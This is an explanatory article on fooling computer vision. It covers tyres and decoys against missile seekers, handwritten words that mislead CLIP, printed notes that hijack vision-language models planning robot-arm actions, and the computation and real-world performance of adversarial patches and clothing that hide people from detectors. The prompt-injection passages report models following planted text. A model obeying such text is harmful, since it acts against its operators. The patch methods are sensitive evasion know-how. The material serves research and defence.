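In 2023, satellite pictures showed Russian bombers at the Engels-2 air base with car tyres laid across their wings. In a CNN report carried by Saudi Gazette as *Russia is covering aircraft with car tires*, a NATO official said the tyres were probably meant to protect against drones, but that NATO didn't know whether they would have any effect. A drone manufacturer suggested they might reduce the aircraft's heat signature, though infrared cameras would still show the planes. Another commentator thought they might stop fragments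 from an explosion overhead.

The War Zone, a defence news site, argued at the time that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that recognise targets by comparing infrared images with stored pictures. Ukraine had recently begun using missiles reported to have infrared imaging seekers.

A missile can make this comparison without a trained detector, for example by computing a correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for unrelated pictures. Take a simplified stored picture in which half the pixels show a bright aircraft and half show dark tarmac. If tyres make a share *f* of the aircraft's pixels look like tarmac, the correlation falls to

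√((1 − f) / (1 + f))

With 30% of the aircraft covered, the value is 0.73. Real seekers are probably more elaborate, and a tyre may be warmer or cooler than the tarmac depending on the weather. But any method that relies on a stored appearance can become less accurate when the appearance changes.

In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at a public event that "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty" recognising a plane with tyres on its wings (CSIS transcript, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, 2024). The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) treated her remark as official confirmation of why Russia was covering aircraft with tyres.

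Moore called the tyres a classic unclassified example. Her remark is decent evidence that tyres affect some models, because her command runs experiments with such software. It is weak evidence about Russia's motive, because in that passage she didn't name Russia or say why anyone had used the tyres. She also gave no figures.

Moore was mainly concerned about how long it takes to update a model. If retraining takes six months, she said, the opponent can respond the next day by putting something else on top. Against an opponent who changes the covering every week, a model updated twice a year would have been trained on the current covering for at most one week in 26. Central Command therefore planned to test tools that would let its own users label new pictures and retrain a model without an engineer beside them.

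Tyres laid on bombers do little to deceive a human analyst. Reporters recognised the aircraft in commercial satellite pictures, which is how the story became public. Russia also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2. These cast no shadow and never move, so an analyst who compares pictures from different days should recognise them as paint. A missile, by contrast, has only seconds to identify its target, and its sensor captures the scene from one direction.

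Altered outlines can also fool people, especially at a distance, and navies painted ships to confuse human observers long before missiles carried cameras. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* describes Russian Black Sea Fleet warships with large areas painted black, probably to break up the silhouette that a missile's software matches.

Software can be harder to fool than a person. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would be a waste of money because an adversary's advanced algorithms would discount it immediately. He suggested that a convincing decoy must also imitate the aircraft's signature and its pattern of life, meaning the routine activity around it. Software that combines weeks of data from several sensors may therefore reject a decoy that would convince a person looking at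 a single photograph.

Tyres on a bomber may stop a seeker from detecting it, while a decoy causes a false alarm and may draw a missile. If a base has 10 bombers and 30 decoys that a seeker can't tell apart, three missiles out of four will go to decoys on average. Using both methods is worse for the attacker, because real bombers get lower scores and decoys get higher ones, and no detection threshold can correct that. How well these methods work in Ukraine is unknown, because none of these accounts compares hit rates for covered and uncovered aircraft.

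### When the disguise is a word

An ordinary detector such as YOLO treats writing as another visual pattern. But models trained on pictures with captions can learn to read, and a word attached to an object can then change how they classify the object. OpenAI reported this in 2021 for CLIP, its model for matching images with text, and noted that the attack needs only pen and paper. CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note on it as an iPod, and The Decoder reports that a dog was misclassified as a pizza in the same way.

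CLIP converts an image and each possible description into vectors, which are lists of numbers. It picks the description whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector, meaning that the two point most nearly in the same direction. OpenAI found units inside CLIP that respond to both a picture of a spider and a picture of the word "spider", so writing in an image can shift the image's vector in the same direction as the object would.

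Suppose a photograph of an apple has a similarity of 0.25 to "apple" and 0.20 to "iPod". CLIP multiplies the similarities by about 100 before applying softmax, which gives 99.3% confidence in "apple". If a note raises the similarity to "iPod" to 0.28, the confidence in "iPod" becomes 95%, even though the similarity to "apple" is still 0.25.

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,162 photographs of objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated word, and on copies with the writing digitally covered. Each model had to choose between the object and the word on the note, so random guessing would score 50%. Across 99 models of CLIP's general type, the visible writing lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. The table shows one version of CLIP and several chat models that accept images.

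| Model | Accuracy with writing covered | Accuracy with writing visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

CLIP did worse than random guessing because it usually chose the written word. Both LLaVA models process images with this version of CLIP, yet the larger one was right about 85% of the time. CLIP's output must therefore still contain information about the object, and a larger language model seems to use it better. Scores for one model design also ranged from 68% to 92% depending on the pictures used to train it.

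Chat models create a further risk because they follow written instructions and may treat a sign in the picture as an instruction. Researchers call this prompt injection. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, 2026) photographed baskets and plastic fruit and vegetables on a table with a printed note in view. They then asked three models to plan where a robot arm should put a fruit. The 20 misleading notes were worded as labels, changes to the sorting rule, claims of authority or contradictions of the command.

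GPT-4o did what the note's writer intended in 27.0% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 29.4% and Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.0%. Spelling out the whole sorting rule in the command, instead of just naming the right basket, raised the rate from 19.2% to 31.8% for GPT-4o and from 21.3% to 41.2% for Gemini.

Samarakoon and colleagues ran 5,670 trials, but these covered only 567 different combinations of picture, command and model. They ran each combination ten times, at a setting that makes a model's repeated answers nearly identical. The models only wrote plans, which no robot arm carried out. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates may not apply to current models.

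In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's written explanation mentioned the note, so a guard who read it would have a good chance of noticing the problem. Hiding all text in the picture before the model processed it stopped every attack, but a system with this protection couldn't read a number plate or a contractor's badge.

Attacks using signs have also worked in less tidy scenes. *Extended to Reality* (2026) tested text written on a whiteboard and other real objects in an office, a home and a suburban neighbourhood. Over 216 frames, the attack success rate was 55.8% against GPT-4o mini and 52.3% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The rate was lowest outdoors, at 43.3–50.3%. These rates can't be compared directly with those for the robot arm because the tasks and texts differed.

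This kind of attack is much harder at a distance. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) varied four physical conditions in tests on models for wearable devices, and distance had the strongest effect. The perimeter camera in the earlier example spreads 1,920 pixels over 100 metres, so a letter 10 cm high covers about two pixels, too few for a person or a model to read. Signs are a more realistic threat at a door or in a corridor.

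None of these experiments used a surveillance system. An automated sentry has this weakness only if one of its models can recognize written words, perhaps because that model generates descriptions of alarms for a guard or accepts typed class names.

### When a guard would fall for it too

A person would recognise a somersaulting Marine, would not mistake an apple for an iPod, and would know that cardboard boxes don't move by themselves. People are much easier to fool when the picture contains little information, as with a head in a river at night, or when the object or sign belongs in the scene. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes SceneTAP, an attack that chooses wording and positions that mislead models but look natural to people.

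Engineers can use this difference to diagnose a miss. If people can see the intruder in the recorded picture, a better detector could in principle find him too. If nobody can, the site probably needs another sensor or a closer camera. A thermal camera can detect a man whose dark clothing hides him from a guard at night, because the clothing does little to hide his body heat.

If guards only look at the camera picture after the software raises an alarm, even a disguise they would easily see through, such as a cardboard box, can succeed by preventing the alarm.

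A guard who checks the cameras without waiting for an alarm has another chance to notice what the system missed. If he cycles through 100 cameras and spends five seconds on each, he returns to the same one every 500 seconds. A box that takes five minutes to cross one camera's view would appear on his screen in about 61% of crossings. He might still overlook it, since people often miss things they rarely see. He loses this chance if the site tells him to look only when an alarm sounds.

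## How adversarial patterns are computed

The Marines in the Squad X trial had to guess what would fool the robot's model. An attacker with a copy of a detector can calculate what will fool it, using the same mathematics engineers use to train it.

During training, software calculates how much a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the model's error. Together, these numbers are the gradient. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the input, which gives the change in the "person" score if each pixel value in the frame rose slightly. The attacker then shifts each pixel value in the direction that lowers the score. Researchers call this a white-box attack because the calculation uses the model's internals. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the model's answers, or a pattern computed on another model.

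### Many small changes in the same direction

Suppose the raw score for "person" were a simple weighted sum of the 1,228,800 numbers in a 640-by-640 colour frame. Each number lies between 0 and 1, and each weight has a size of 0.001. An attacker changes every number by 1/255, one grey level in an ordinary image file, always in the direction that lowers the score. The total change is

(1/255) × 0.001 × 1,228,800 = 4.8

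A raw score of 3 drops to −1.8, and the confidence score from 0.95 to 0.14, though nobody could see the difference in the picture. If the attacker had instead moved each number up or down at random, the effects would mostly have cancelled out, and the raw score would typically have changed by about 0.004. A detector can therefore tolerate ordinary camera noise and still fail on a calculated pattern of the same strength.

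Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this argument into a one-step attack on real networks, the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the model's error on image *x* with correct label *y*, θ stands for the weights, ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel, and η is the resulting noise. In tests on handwritten digits, this noise raised a linear model's error rate at telling 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes were a quarter of the full brightness range and therefore visible, but people could still read the digits easily. In a demonstration on a photograph, a change about the size of the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image caused a misclassification.

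### From invisible noise to a visible patch

An intruder can change only the surfaces he wears or carries, so he affects far fewer pixels than someone who could edit the camera's image directly. He also has to change those pixels by much more, because a change of one grey level would be lost among printing errors and sensor noise.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, a paper on defences, write the two problems in nearly the same form. In both, the attacker chooses the change δ that makes the model's loss L as large as possible:

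- whole-image noise: maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with no pixel changing by more than ε
- patch: maximise L(f(x + M ⊙ δ), y), with no pixel changing by more than β

The mask M is 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else, so multiplying by it confines the change to the patch. In practice ε is often 4/255, while β can be as large as 1, the whole range from black to white. In the weighted-sum example, the effect depends on the number of pixels changed times the change to each, so a patch covering 4/255 of the frame, or about 1.6%, could have as much effect as noise over the whole frame. In a 640-by-640 frame, that patch would be a square about 80 pixels wide. This estimate is the best case for the attacker, since a grey pixel can't change by the full range.

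In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) computed a patch that worked in any scene, not just in one chosen photograph. When they put a sticker designed for the class "toaster" on a table, a classifier labelled the photograph a toaster with 99% confidence. The classifier gave the photograph a single label, so the sticker only had to produce a stronger response than everything else on the table.

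The patch does not have to touch its target, even when the model is a detector. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, describes a patch by Liu and colleagues that can be placed anywhere in an image and make a detector miss every object in it. Patches computed on YOLO cut its mean average precision from 65.70% to 0.02%. This works because a candidate box's score also depends on pixels well outside the box.

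### Surviving the camera

In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed spectacle frames that fooled face recognition. The pattern had to work in many poses, so they computed it over a large set of images instead of a single one (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, 2019). Also in 2016, another group showed that altered pictures could still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed, but they had photographed the pages almost straight on. In 2017 Lu and colleagues argued that such attacks would rarely survive realistic changes in viewpoint, according to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019).

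Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) answered this objection in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* with a method called expectation over transformation, in which an attacker chooses a pattern by its average effect across different views. Suppose one pattern lowers a detector's confidence to 0.02 when the pattern faces the camera but leaves it at 0.90 after a slight turn, while a second pattern lowers it to 0.30 in both positions. An attacker who tests only the front view will choose the first. An attacker who averages the two views will choose the second, because its average is 0.30 and the first's is 0.46. The second pattern also keeps the detector's confidence below a threshold of 0.5 in both positions.

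In general form, the method searches for the altered object x′ that maximises

E_{t∼T}[log P(y_t | t(x′))] − λ × E_{t∼T}[d(t(x′), t(x))]

T is a collection of effects that might alter how the object appears to the model, such as changes in scale, rotation, lighting and camera noise, and *t* is one random draw from it. The first term is the average log probability of y_t, the class the attacker wants. In the second term, *d* measures how different the altered object looks from the original *x*, and λ sets the weight given to that difference. The software can't compute the average over every possible view, so at each step it draws a few at random and averages their gradients. Patch attacks usually leave out the second term, since a patch is visible anyway.

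Athalye and colleagues first tested 1,000 altered images, each under 1,000 random transformations. The classifier, Inception-v3, gave the attacker's chosen class 96.4% of the time. For 200 simulated 3D objects, the average was 83.4%, with a wide spread. They then printed a turtle and a baseball in colour and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59.

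Two objects are a small sample, but the result refuted the claim that such patterns can't survive a change of angle. Making a pattern work from a wider range of views generally required more visible changes to the surface.

Attackers also face distribution shift, because they compute the pattern on simulated views but need it to work in real ones. Nobody can simulate every effect of lighting, ink and camera lens. If a condition at the real site lies outside the simulated range T, the calculation does not ensure that the pattern will work there.

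### Road signs and the first detectors

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier label it a speed limit sign. The classifier did so in all of the laboratory images and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle.

Lu and colleagues obtained data from the sign team and reported the opposite result for detectors in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Both results can be right, because a detector scores many overlapping boxes and can find the sign if the attack fails on even one of them.

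By 2018 two groups, including Eykholt's, had computed stop-sign patterns against object detectors. According to Thys and colleagues, one group attacked Faster R-CNN, and the other computed its pattern on YOLOv2 and found that it also worked on Faster R-CNN.

### A loss for hiding people

People are harder to hide than stop signs because they differ in clothing, size and posture. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey of the field's first decade, credits Thys and colleagues with the first physical attack on person detection. They computed a pattern for a square of cardboard about 40 cm wide by minimising

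L = L_obj + α × L_nps + β × L_tv

The first term, L_obj, is the highest objectness score in the image. YOLOv2, a detector from 2017, gives each candidate box an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object, and separate class scores. A frame of 416 by 416 pixels produces 845 candidates. The loss uses the maximum because a single box above the threshold causes an alarm. If nine boxes on a man score 0.05 and a tenth scores 0.90, the average is 0.135, but the system still detects him.

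L_nps is the non-printability score, which adds up the distance from each patch pixel to the nearest colour a printer can produce:

L_nps = Σ_p min_c |p − c|

Here *p* runs over the pixels of the patch and *c* over the printable colours. Without this term, the calculation could produce a vivid green that works on screen but prints as a different colour.

L_tv, the total variation, measures roughness by comparing each pixel with the next one down and the next one across:

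L_tv = Σ √((p_{i,j} − p_{i+1,j})² + (p_{i,j} − p_{i,j+1})²)

A fine black-and-white checkerboard has a very high total variation, and it turns uniformly grey when the camera is far enough away for each sensor pixel to cover several squares. Penalising total variation favours larger areas of similar colour, which lose less detail in the camera image. The weights α and β balance the two penalties against the attack, because a plain square in a printable colour would minimise both penalties without hiding anyone from the detector.

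*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) traces both penalties to Sharif's glasses. Its method builds on that of Thys and colleagues, but also groups neighbouring pixels into blocks of one colour so that the pattern survives changes of scale better. Bagley and colleagues still computed their patches on YOLOv2, to allow comparison with earlier work, so much of this literature concerns a detector that was eight years old by 2025.

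Thys and colleagues ran the detector on photographs of pedestrians from the Inria collection. They pasted the current patch onto each person the detector found, with random changes of size, angle and brightness, and adjusted the patch to lower the detection scores. On separate test photographs, with a threshold of 0.4, the detector still found 26.5% of the people carrying the best patch.

The detector found 87.1% of people with a patch of random noise, so covering part of the body accounted for 13 points of the drop and the computed pattern for another 61. The figure for people without a patch is 100% by definition, because the researchers counted only people the detector had already found.

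A patch's effectiveness depended heavily on which score it was computed to lower. A patch that targeted only the "person" class score left 77.6% detected, hardly better than a noise patch. Lowering the product of the class and objectness scores left 39.3% detected. Patches that targeted the class score tended to push the detector towards another class, and one of them looked like a teddy bear.

All these percentages come from patches pasted into photographs. Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding a printed patch. They report that it worked quite well if held in the right position, but they don't say how often it worked.

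### From cardboard to clothing

A shirt stretches and folds as its wearer moves, which distorts a pattern designed for flat cardboard. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) filmed people walking in a shirt with a printed checkerboard and recorded how the corners of the squares moved. They interpolated the movement of the rest of the cloth from these points and added the distortions to the random transformations in the average. They also replaced the printability penalty with a model of how printing changes each colour, which they fitted to printed samples.

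Researchers computed the pattern from 2,003 video frames, printed it on a white T-shirt and filmed 24 test videos of two or three people walking, one of them in the shirt. A frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer but detected a companion in ordinary clothes. The account of the Marines' trial describes no such control.

| Pattern on the shirt | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, physical | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, physical |
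|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Thys and colleagues | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| Xu and colleagues, without cloth movement | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| Xu and colleagues, with cloth movement | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

The attack success rates in the table are the percentage of frames in which the attack worked. Modelling the cloth raised the rate against YOLOv2 by 20 percentage points in the physical test, which is good evidence that folding was a large part of the problem. The 57% figure is the average of 64% indoors, 47% outdoors, and 59% with new people in new places. In a separate test of postures, the rate fell to 32% when the wearer sat down and hid part of the pattern.

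Xu and colleagues set the detection threshold at 0.7, which makes the attack easier, but the shirt still failed in 43% of frames. Whether it would prevent an alarm depends on how the missed detections cluster and how many frames the tracker requires.

An attacker who doesn't know which detector a site uses can compute a single pattern against several models. Xu and colleagues did this for YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN. When they minimised the average loss of the two detectors, the digital success rate was 60% for YOLOv2 but only 32% for Faster R-CNN. Giving more weight to whichever detector was harder to fool changed the rates to 53% and 47%. With both methods, the success rate against each detector was lower than when the pattern targeted that detector alone.

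A patch on the chest also disappears from view when the wearer turns around. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a pattern that covers the whole garment. Tiling an ordinary patch across the fabric doesn't work well, because the camera mostly sees pieces of several copies. In digital tests, the original patch of Thys and colleagues reduced YOLOv2's average precision from 1 to 0.35, but random cuts from a tiled version reduced it only to 0.83.

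Hu and colleagues instead added random cuts to the transformations they averaged over when computing the pattern, so that any piece of the cloth would have an effect. They treated the repeating unit as if its opposite edges were joined, so a cut across the seam between two copies was as likely as any other. Random cuts from this texture reduced the detector's average precision to 0.36.

A tailor then made clothes from the printed cloth. Three people wearing them turned slowly in front of a camera 2 metres away, indoors and outdoors, which gave 192 frames for each garment. The attack worked better when the camera could see more of the cloth. Its average success rate against YOLOv2 was 89% for a dress, 77% for a T-shirt and 29% for a skirt, compared with 9% for a texture of random colours.

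These rates average the results at nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, so they aren't comparable with the 57% for the earlier shirt. They also include frames in which the detector drew a box that overlapped the person too little to count as a detection. A sentry could still raise an alarm for such a box, so the rates may overstate how often the clothes would have prevented an alarm. With three wearers and six short videos per garment, the 192 frames amount to far fewer than 192 independent trials.

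### Hiding, inventing and renaming

In all three studies of person detection, the pattern is meant to hide someone. An attacker can use the same calculation for other purposes by changing the loss. He can create a false detection by maximising the "person" score at a place where nobody is standing, or change a target's class by maximising the score of the class he prefers, as with the turtle that was classified as a rifle.

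For a sentry that raises alarms only for people and vehicles, making the detector label a person as a teddy bear has the same result as hiding him. A guard can dismiss a single ghost object, but repeated ones would add to the false alarms. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) mentions flooding a system with ghost objects as an aim in its own right. The survey also covers attacks that make a tracker confuse one person with another, and attacks on visible and thermal cameras at the same time.

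Hiding a person is in one respect harder than creating a phantom, because every box on the person must stay below the threshold in frame after frame, while a phantom needs only one box above it for as long as the tracker requires.

Published success rates also depend on whether an attack must produce a specific wrong label or just any wrong label. The classifier gave the baseball the intended label, espresso, in 59% of photographs, but it was wrong in some way in 90%.

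### Why such patterns exist

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed networks' vulnerability to adversarial patterns on linearity. Engineers build networks from parts that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train, and many small changes to the input then add up as they do in a weighted sum. The success of a single step along the gradient supports this explanation, as does the fact that a purely linear model fails in the same way. The linear model proves that linearity is enough to cause the problem, but the cause in a deep network could still be something else.

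*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network is linear around an image. If it were, the image and its altered copy would lie in the same linear region. They didn't, and the network's output changed slope more often in the direction of the attack than in random directions. This rules out the strict version of the explanation. A looser version can survive, because the number of slope changes doesn't measure their size, and an output with many small changes can still be nearly linear.

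Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the data. They call a feature *f* useful if it agrees with the correct label *y* on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst change δ that an attacker is allowed to make:

useful: E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ above 0

robust: E[min_δ y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ above 0

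Suppose a faint texture indicates the right class in 95% of images and the outline does so in 90%. If each correct indication scores +1 and each wrong one −1, the texture averages 0.90 and the outline 0.80, so training favours the texture. If an attacker can make the texture indicate the wrong class in every image with a small change, its average falls to −1, while the outline's stays at 0.80. The model has learned a real pattern in the images, but one that people don't use and an attacker can easily change. Unlike the sandy ground in the earlier vehicle example, which failed because the site changed, a texture like this could remain reliable at every site until somebody interfered with it.

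"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment with a deliberately mislabelled training set. The researchers took a photograph of a dog, for example, altered it imperceptibly until a standard model classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". A new model trained only on such pictures classified ordinary photographs with good accuracy. Because the pictures' visible content didn't match their labels, the new model must have learned from the imperceptible changes, and the patterns it learned must also occur in photographs of real cats.

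In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep only the features used by a model that resists attacks. Ordinary training on these images produced a considerably more resistant model. Training on images rebuilt with a standard model produced an accurate model with almost no resistance. Both results held when the new model had a different architecture, so the images didn't simply encode the first model's weights.

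Such features can't explain every adversarial image. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial images from which a new model learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one model's weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the hidden features are useful in any general sense. It argues that if they were, a model should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

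Retraining might remove a blind spot that belongs to one set of weights, but a detector would probably relearn a feature of the data each time it was retrained on the same images. Other companies' detectors trained on those images would learn it too, so a pattern that exploited the feature should transfer from one detector to another.

YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN were both trained on the COCO photographs, yet in digital tests a T-shirt pattern computed on one fooled the other in only 10–13% of frames. Most of the pattern's effect therefore seems to have been specific to the detector it was computed on. Hu and colleagues found that their textures still had some effect on other detectors, though they too describe the transfer as not very good.

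It is also unclear how far either explanation applies to patches, because most of the evidence concerns faint noise and classifiers. A large visible patch may work partly by looking like a very strong example of something else, as the teddy bear did. This can't be the full explanation, because Thys and colleagues' most effective patch targeted objectness and was less specific to any one class.

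## How printed patterns perform outside the laboratory

In most published experiments, the researchers choose the detector, the camera and where the person wearing the pattern stands. At a guarded site, the owner has made those choices, and an intruder may not know any of them. Every difference between the experiment and the site can make the pattern less effective, and researchers have measured some of these effects much better than others.

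### A patch at 50 metres

Suppose a camera produces pictures 1,920 pixels wide and has a 60-degree field of view. At a distance of *d* metres, the picture covers a width of 2 × *d* × tan 30°, or about 1.15 × *d* metres. A patch 24 cm wide therefore spans

0.24 × 1,920 / (1.15 × *d*) ≈ 400 / *d* pixels

This gives 80 pixels at 5 m, 20 at 20 m and 8 at 50 m. Many detectors first shrink the frame to a width of 640 pixels, which reduces these counts to about 27, 7 and 3.

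At 20 m, each pixel of the shrunken frame averages the colours over 3.6 cm of the patch, so finer detail disappears. At 50 m, the whole pattern covers only about three by three pixels, while the person wearing it is about 19 pixels tall, which may be enough for a good detector to find them. Over a considerable range of distances, the frame may therefore show a recognisable person but very little of the pattern.

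The patch's effect depends on how many pixels it spans, not on distance itself. Through a lens with a 10-degree view, the same patch at 50 m spans about 53 pixels. Zooming in, or running the detector on full-resolution sections of the frame, makes people easier to detect but also preserves more of the pattern.

Published tests place the patch close to the camera. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, printed a patch of exactly this size and tested it at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. They report high success rates and describe 1.5 m as typical of "far-range" surveillance. At that distance the patch would span about 267 pixels on the camera above, 33 times as many as at 50 m.

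Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed 30 patches at 3, 6 and 9 m. The detector's average precision on people rose from 60% at 3 m to 85% at 9 m, so the patches lost much of their effect as the distance increased. The test had 540 frames, or 18 per patch, to cover three distances, five light levels and a wide range of angles. The overall trend is therefore more reliable than the result for any one patch under any one condition.

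In a more controlled test, Bagley and colleagues put a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities so that they could change the pattern without moving anything else. They also showed a black square and random noise for comparison. Between 2 and 9 m, the computed patterns tended to become less effective with distance, but the results were erratic, with large spikes that the researchers tentatively attributed to lighting and the camera.

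The detector's scores also fell with distance when the screen was black or showed noise. Without these comparison patterns, a low score at 9 m would have looked as if the computed pattern had worked, when the figure was smaller and harder to detect.

None of these three studies reports results beyond 9 m, although perimeter cameras often cover much longer distances. The pixel arithmetic gives good reason to expect small patches to fail at 20 or 50 m, but it is not a measurement. It gives less reason to expect failure from clothing with a coarse all-over pattern, because a camera can resolve larger shapes from farther away.

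### Turning away and stepping into shade

A flat patch looks narrower as its wearer turns. At 30 degrees from the camera it has 87% of its full width, and at 60 degrees it has half. Bagley and colleagues expected their patterns to work best head-on and to weaken steadily towards the sides. The results matched this only roughly, and some patterns still had an effect at the most extreme angles tested, 45 degrees to either side. With real people instead of cut-outs, the patches failed in most cases where the wearer turned or changed position.

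Zheng and colleagues also found that patches were most effective when viewed nearly head-on. Even with software meant to remove the patches, average precision was 30–50% lower within about 30 degrees of head-on than at other angles.

*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), by Jiajun Lu and three colleagues, argued that printed adversarial patterns rarely survive real changes in light, distance and angle. The argument is strongest when the target or the camera is moving. When someone walks towards a camera, the distance changes with every step, so the pattern has to work over the whole approach.

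Later the same year, however, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) reported patterns that fooled both Faster R-CNN and YOLO, including on physical objects, although the patterns required large changes to the image.

The best evidence on how much simplified tests exaggerate comes from road signs. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, took street photographs containing 14,651 real signs and worked out how a patch would look on each one. They tilted the patch to match the sign and then adjusted its brightness and contrast with

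relit patch = α × patch + β

For a sign in shade, the multiplier α might be 0.4 and the offset β 0.1. Black areas of the patch would then go from 0 to 0.1 and white areas from 1 to 0.5, so the pattern would lose more than half its contrast. To check the method, the researchers photographed real signs with and without a printed patch and compared the photographs with their simulations.

Hingun and colleagues computed patches using full access to three ordinary detectors. In a simple simulation of the kind common in earlier papers, a patch 10 inches (25 cm) square made the detectors miss or mislabel 57–89% of the signs they had previously recognised. With realistic rendering, the figure was 28–39%. Two patches of 10 by 20 inches raised it to 82–86%, but they covered a large part of the sign.

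Lighting mattered more than geometry. Leaving out the brightness and contrast adjustment raised the attack success rate by 23 percentage points for one detector and 14 for another. The simple simulation also poorly predicted which types of sign were vulnerable, so researchers can't correct its results by subtracting a fixed amount.

In the T-shirt study, the attack's success rate fell less, from 74% in the digital test against YOLOv2 to 57% in the physical one. But the digital test already allowed for folding cloth and printed colours, so fewer real-world effects were left to lower the physical result.

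The effect of light at a particular site is harder to predict. Zheng and colleagues found that patches became less effective as the light got brighter, whereas under the REAP formula, shade should weaken a pattern by flattening its contrast. Bright light may have made the people clearer to the detector or caused glare on the print. Either way, a test at noon gives little idea of how the same pattern would perform at dusk.

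### Unknown cameras and unknown detectors

A camera also alters the picture before the detector processes it. It sets the exposure, corrects the colour balance, smooths noise, sharpens edges and compresses the video. Compression is a particular problem for small patterns, because most surveillance video stores colour at half the resolution of brightness in each direction. A patch eight pixels wide has only four colour samples across.

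There is little published evidence on how much the choice of camera matters. Zheng and colleagues took all their pictures with an iPhone 16 Pro, whose automatic processing differs from that of a typical surveillance camera. Bagley and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the choice of camera can considerably change an attack's strength. Dela Cruz and colleagues conclude that claims about attacks and defences should be tested on more than one camera.

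Some newer patterns are designed for varied conditions. Yan and colleagues computed their pattern, TriPatch, with random changes in brightness, noise and perspective. It lowers the detector's confidence, shifts the detector's bounding boxes away from the person and interferes with the step that deletes overlapping boxes, so that one part of the detector can't make up for an error in another.

Yan and colleagues compared TriPatch with CAP, a patch designed to work with any camera. CAP reduced average precision to 3–36% across eight detectors, and TriPatch reduced it to 1–28%. But they pasted both patches into existing photographs, so the comparison can't show how well either would work with a different camera.

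Researchers can more easily test whether a pattern works on an unknown detector, at least digitally. Bagley and colleagues computed patches on YOLOv2 and tried them on other detectors, including DETR, which uses a different type of network, and several sizes of YOLOv5. The table shows average precision in detecting people, where 100% means the patch had no effect.

| Detector | Random noise | Patch of Thys and colleagues | Patch of Bagley and colleagues |
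|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (used to compute the patches) | 92% | 25% | 22% |
| YOLOv5, smallest | 92% | 35% | 27% |
| YOLOv5, medium | 97% | 74% | 62% |
| YOLOv5, largest | 88% | 81% | 78% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95% | 73% | 69% |
| DETR | 78% | 51% | 49% |

The patches worked almost as well on the smallest YOLOv5 as on YOLOv2, but had little effect on the largest. Random noise alone lowered the largest model's score to 88%, and the computed patterns lowered it by only another 7 to 10 points. The difference between model sizes matters for cameras that run the detector themselves, since they can often run only a small model.

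Bagley and colleagues also tried their patches on unfamiliar detectors in the physical test, and write that the results "were not good enough to be reported". They deserve credit for mentioning this, because omitting failed tests makes attacks look more effective in the published record than they are.

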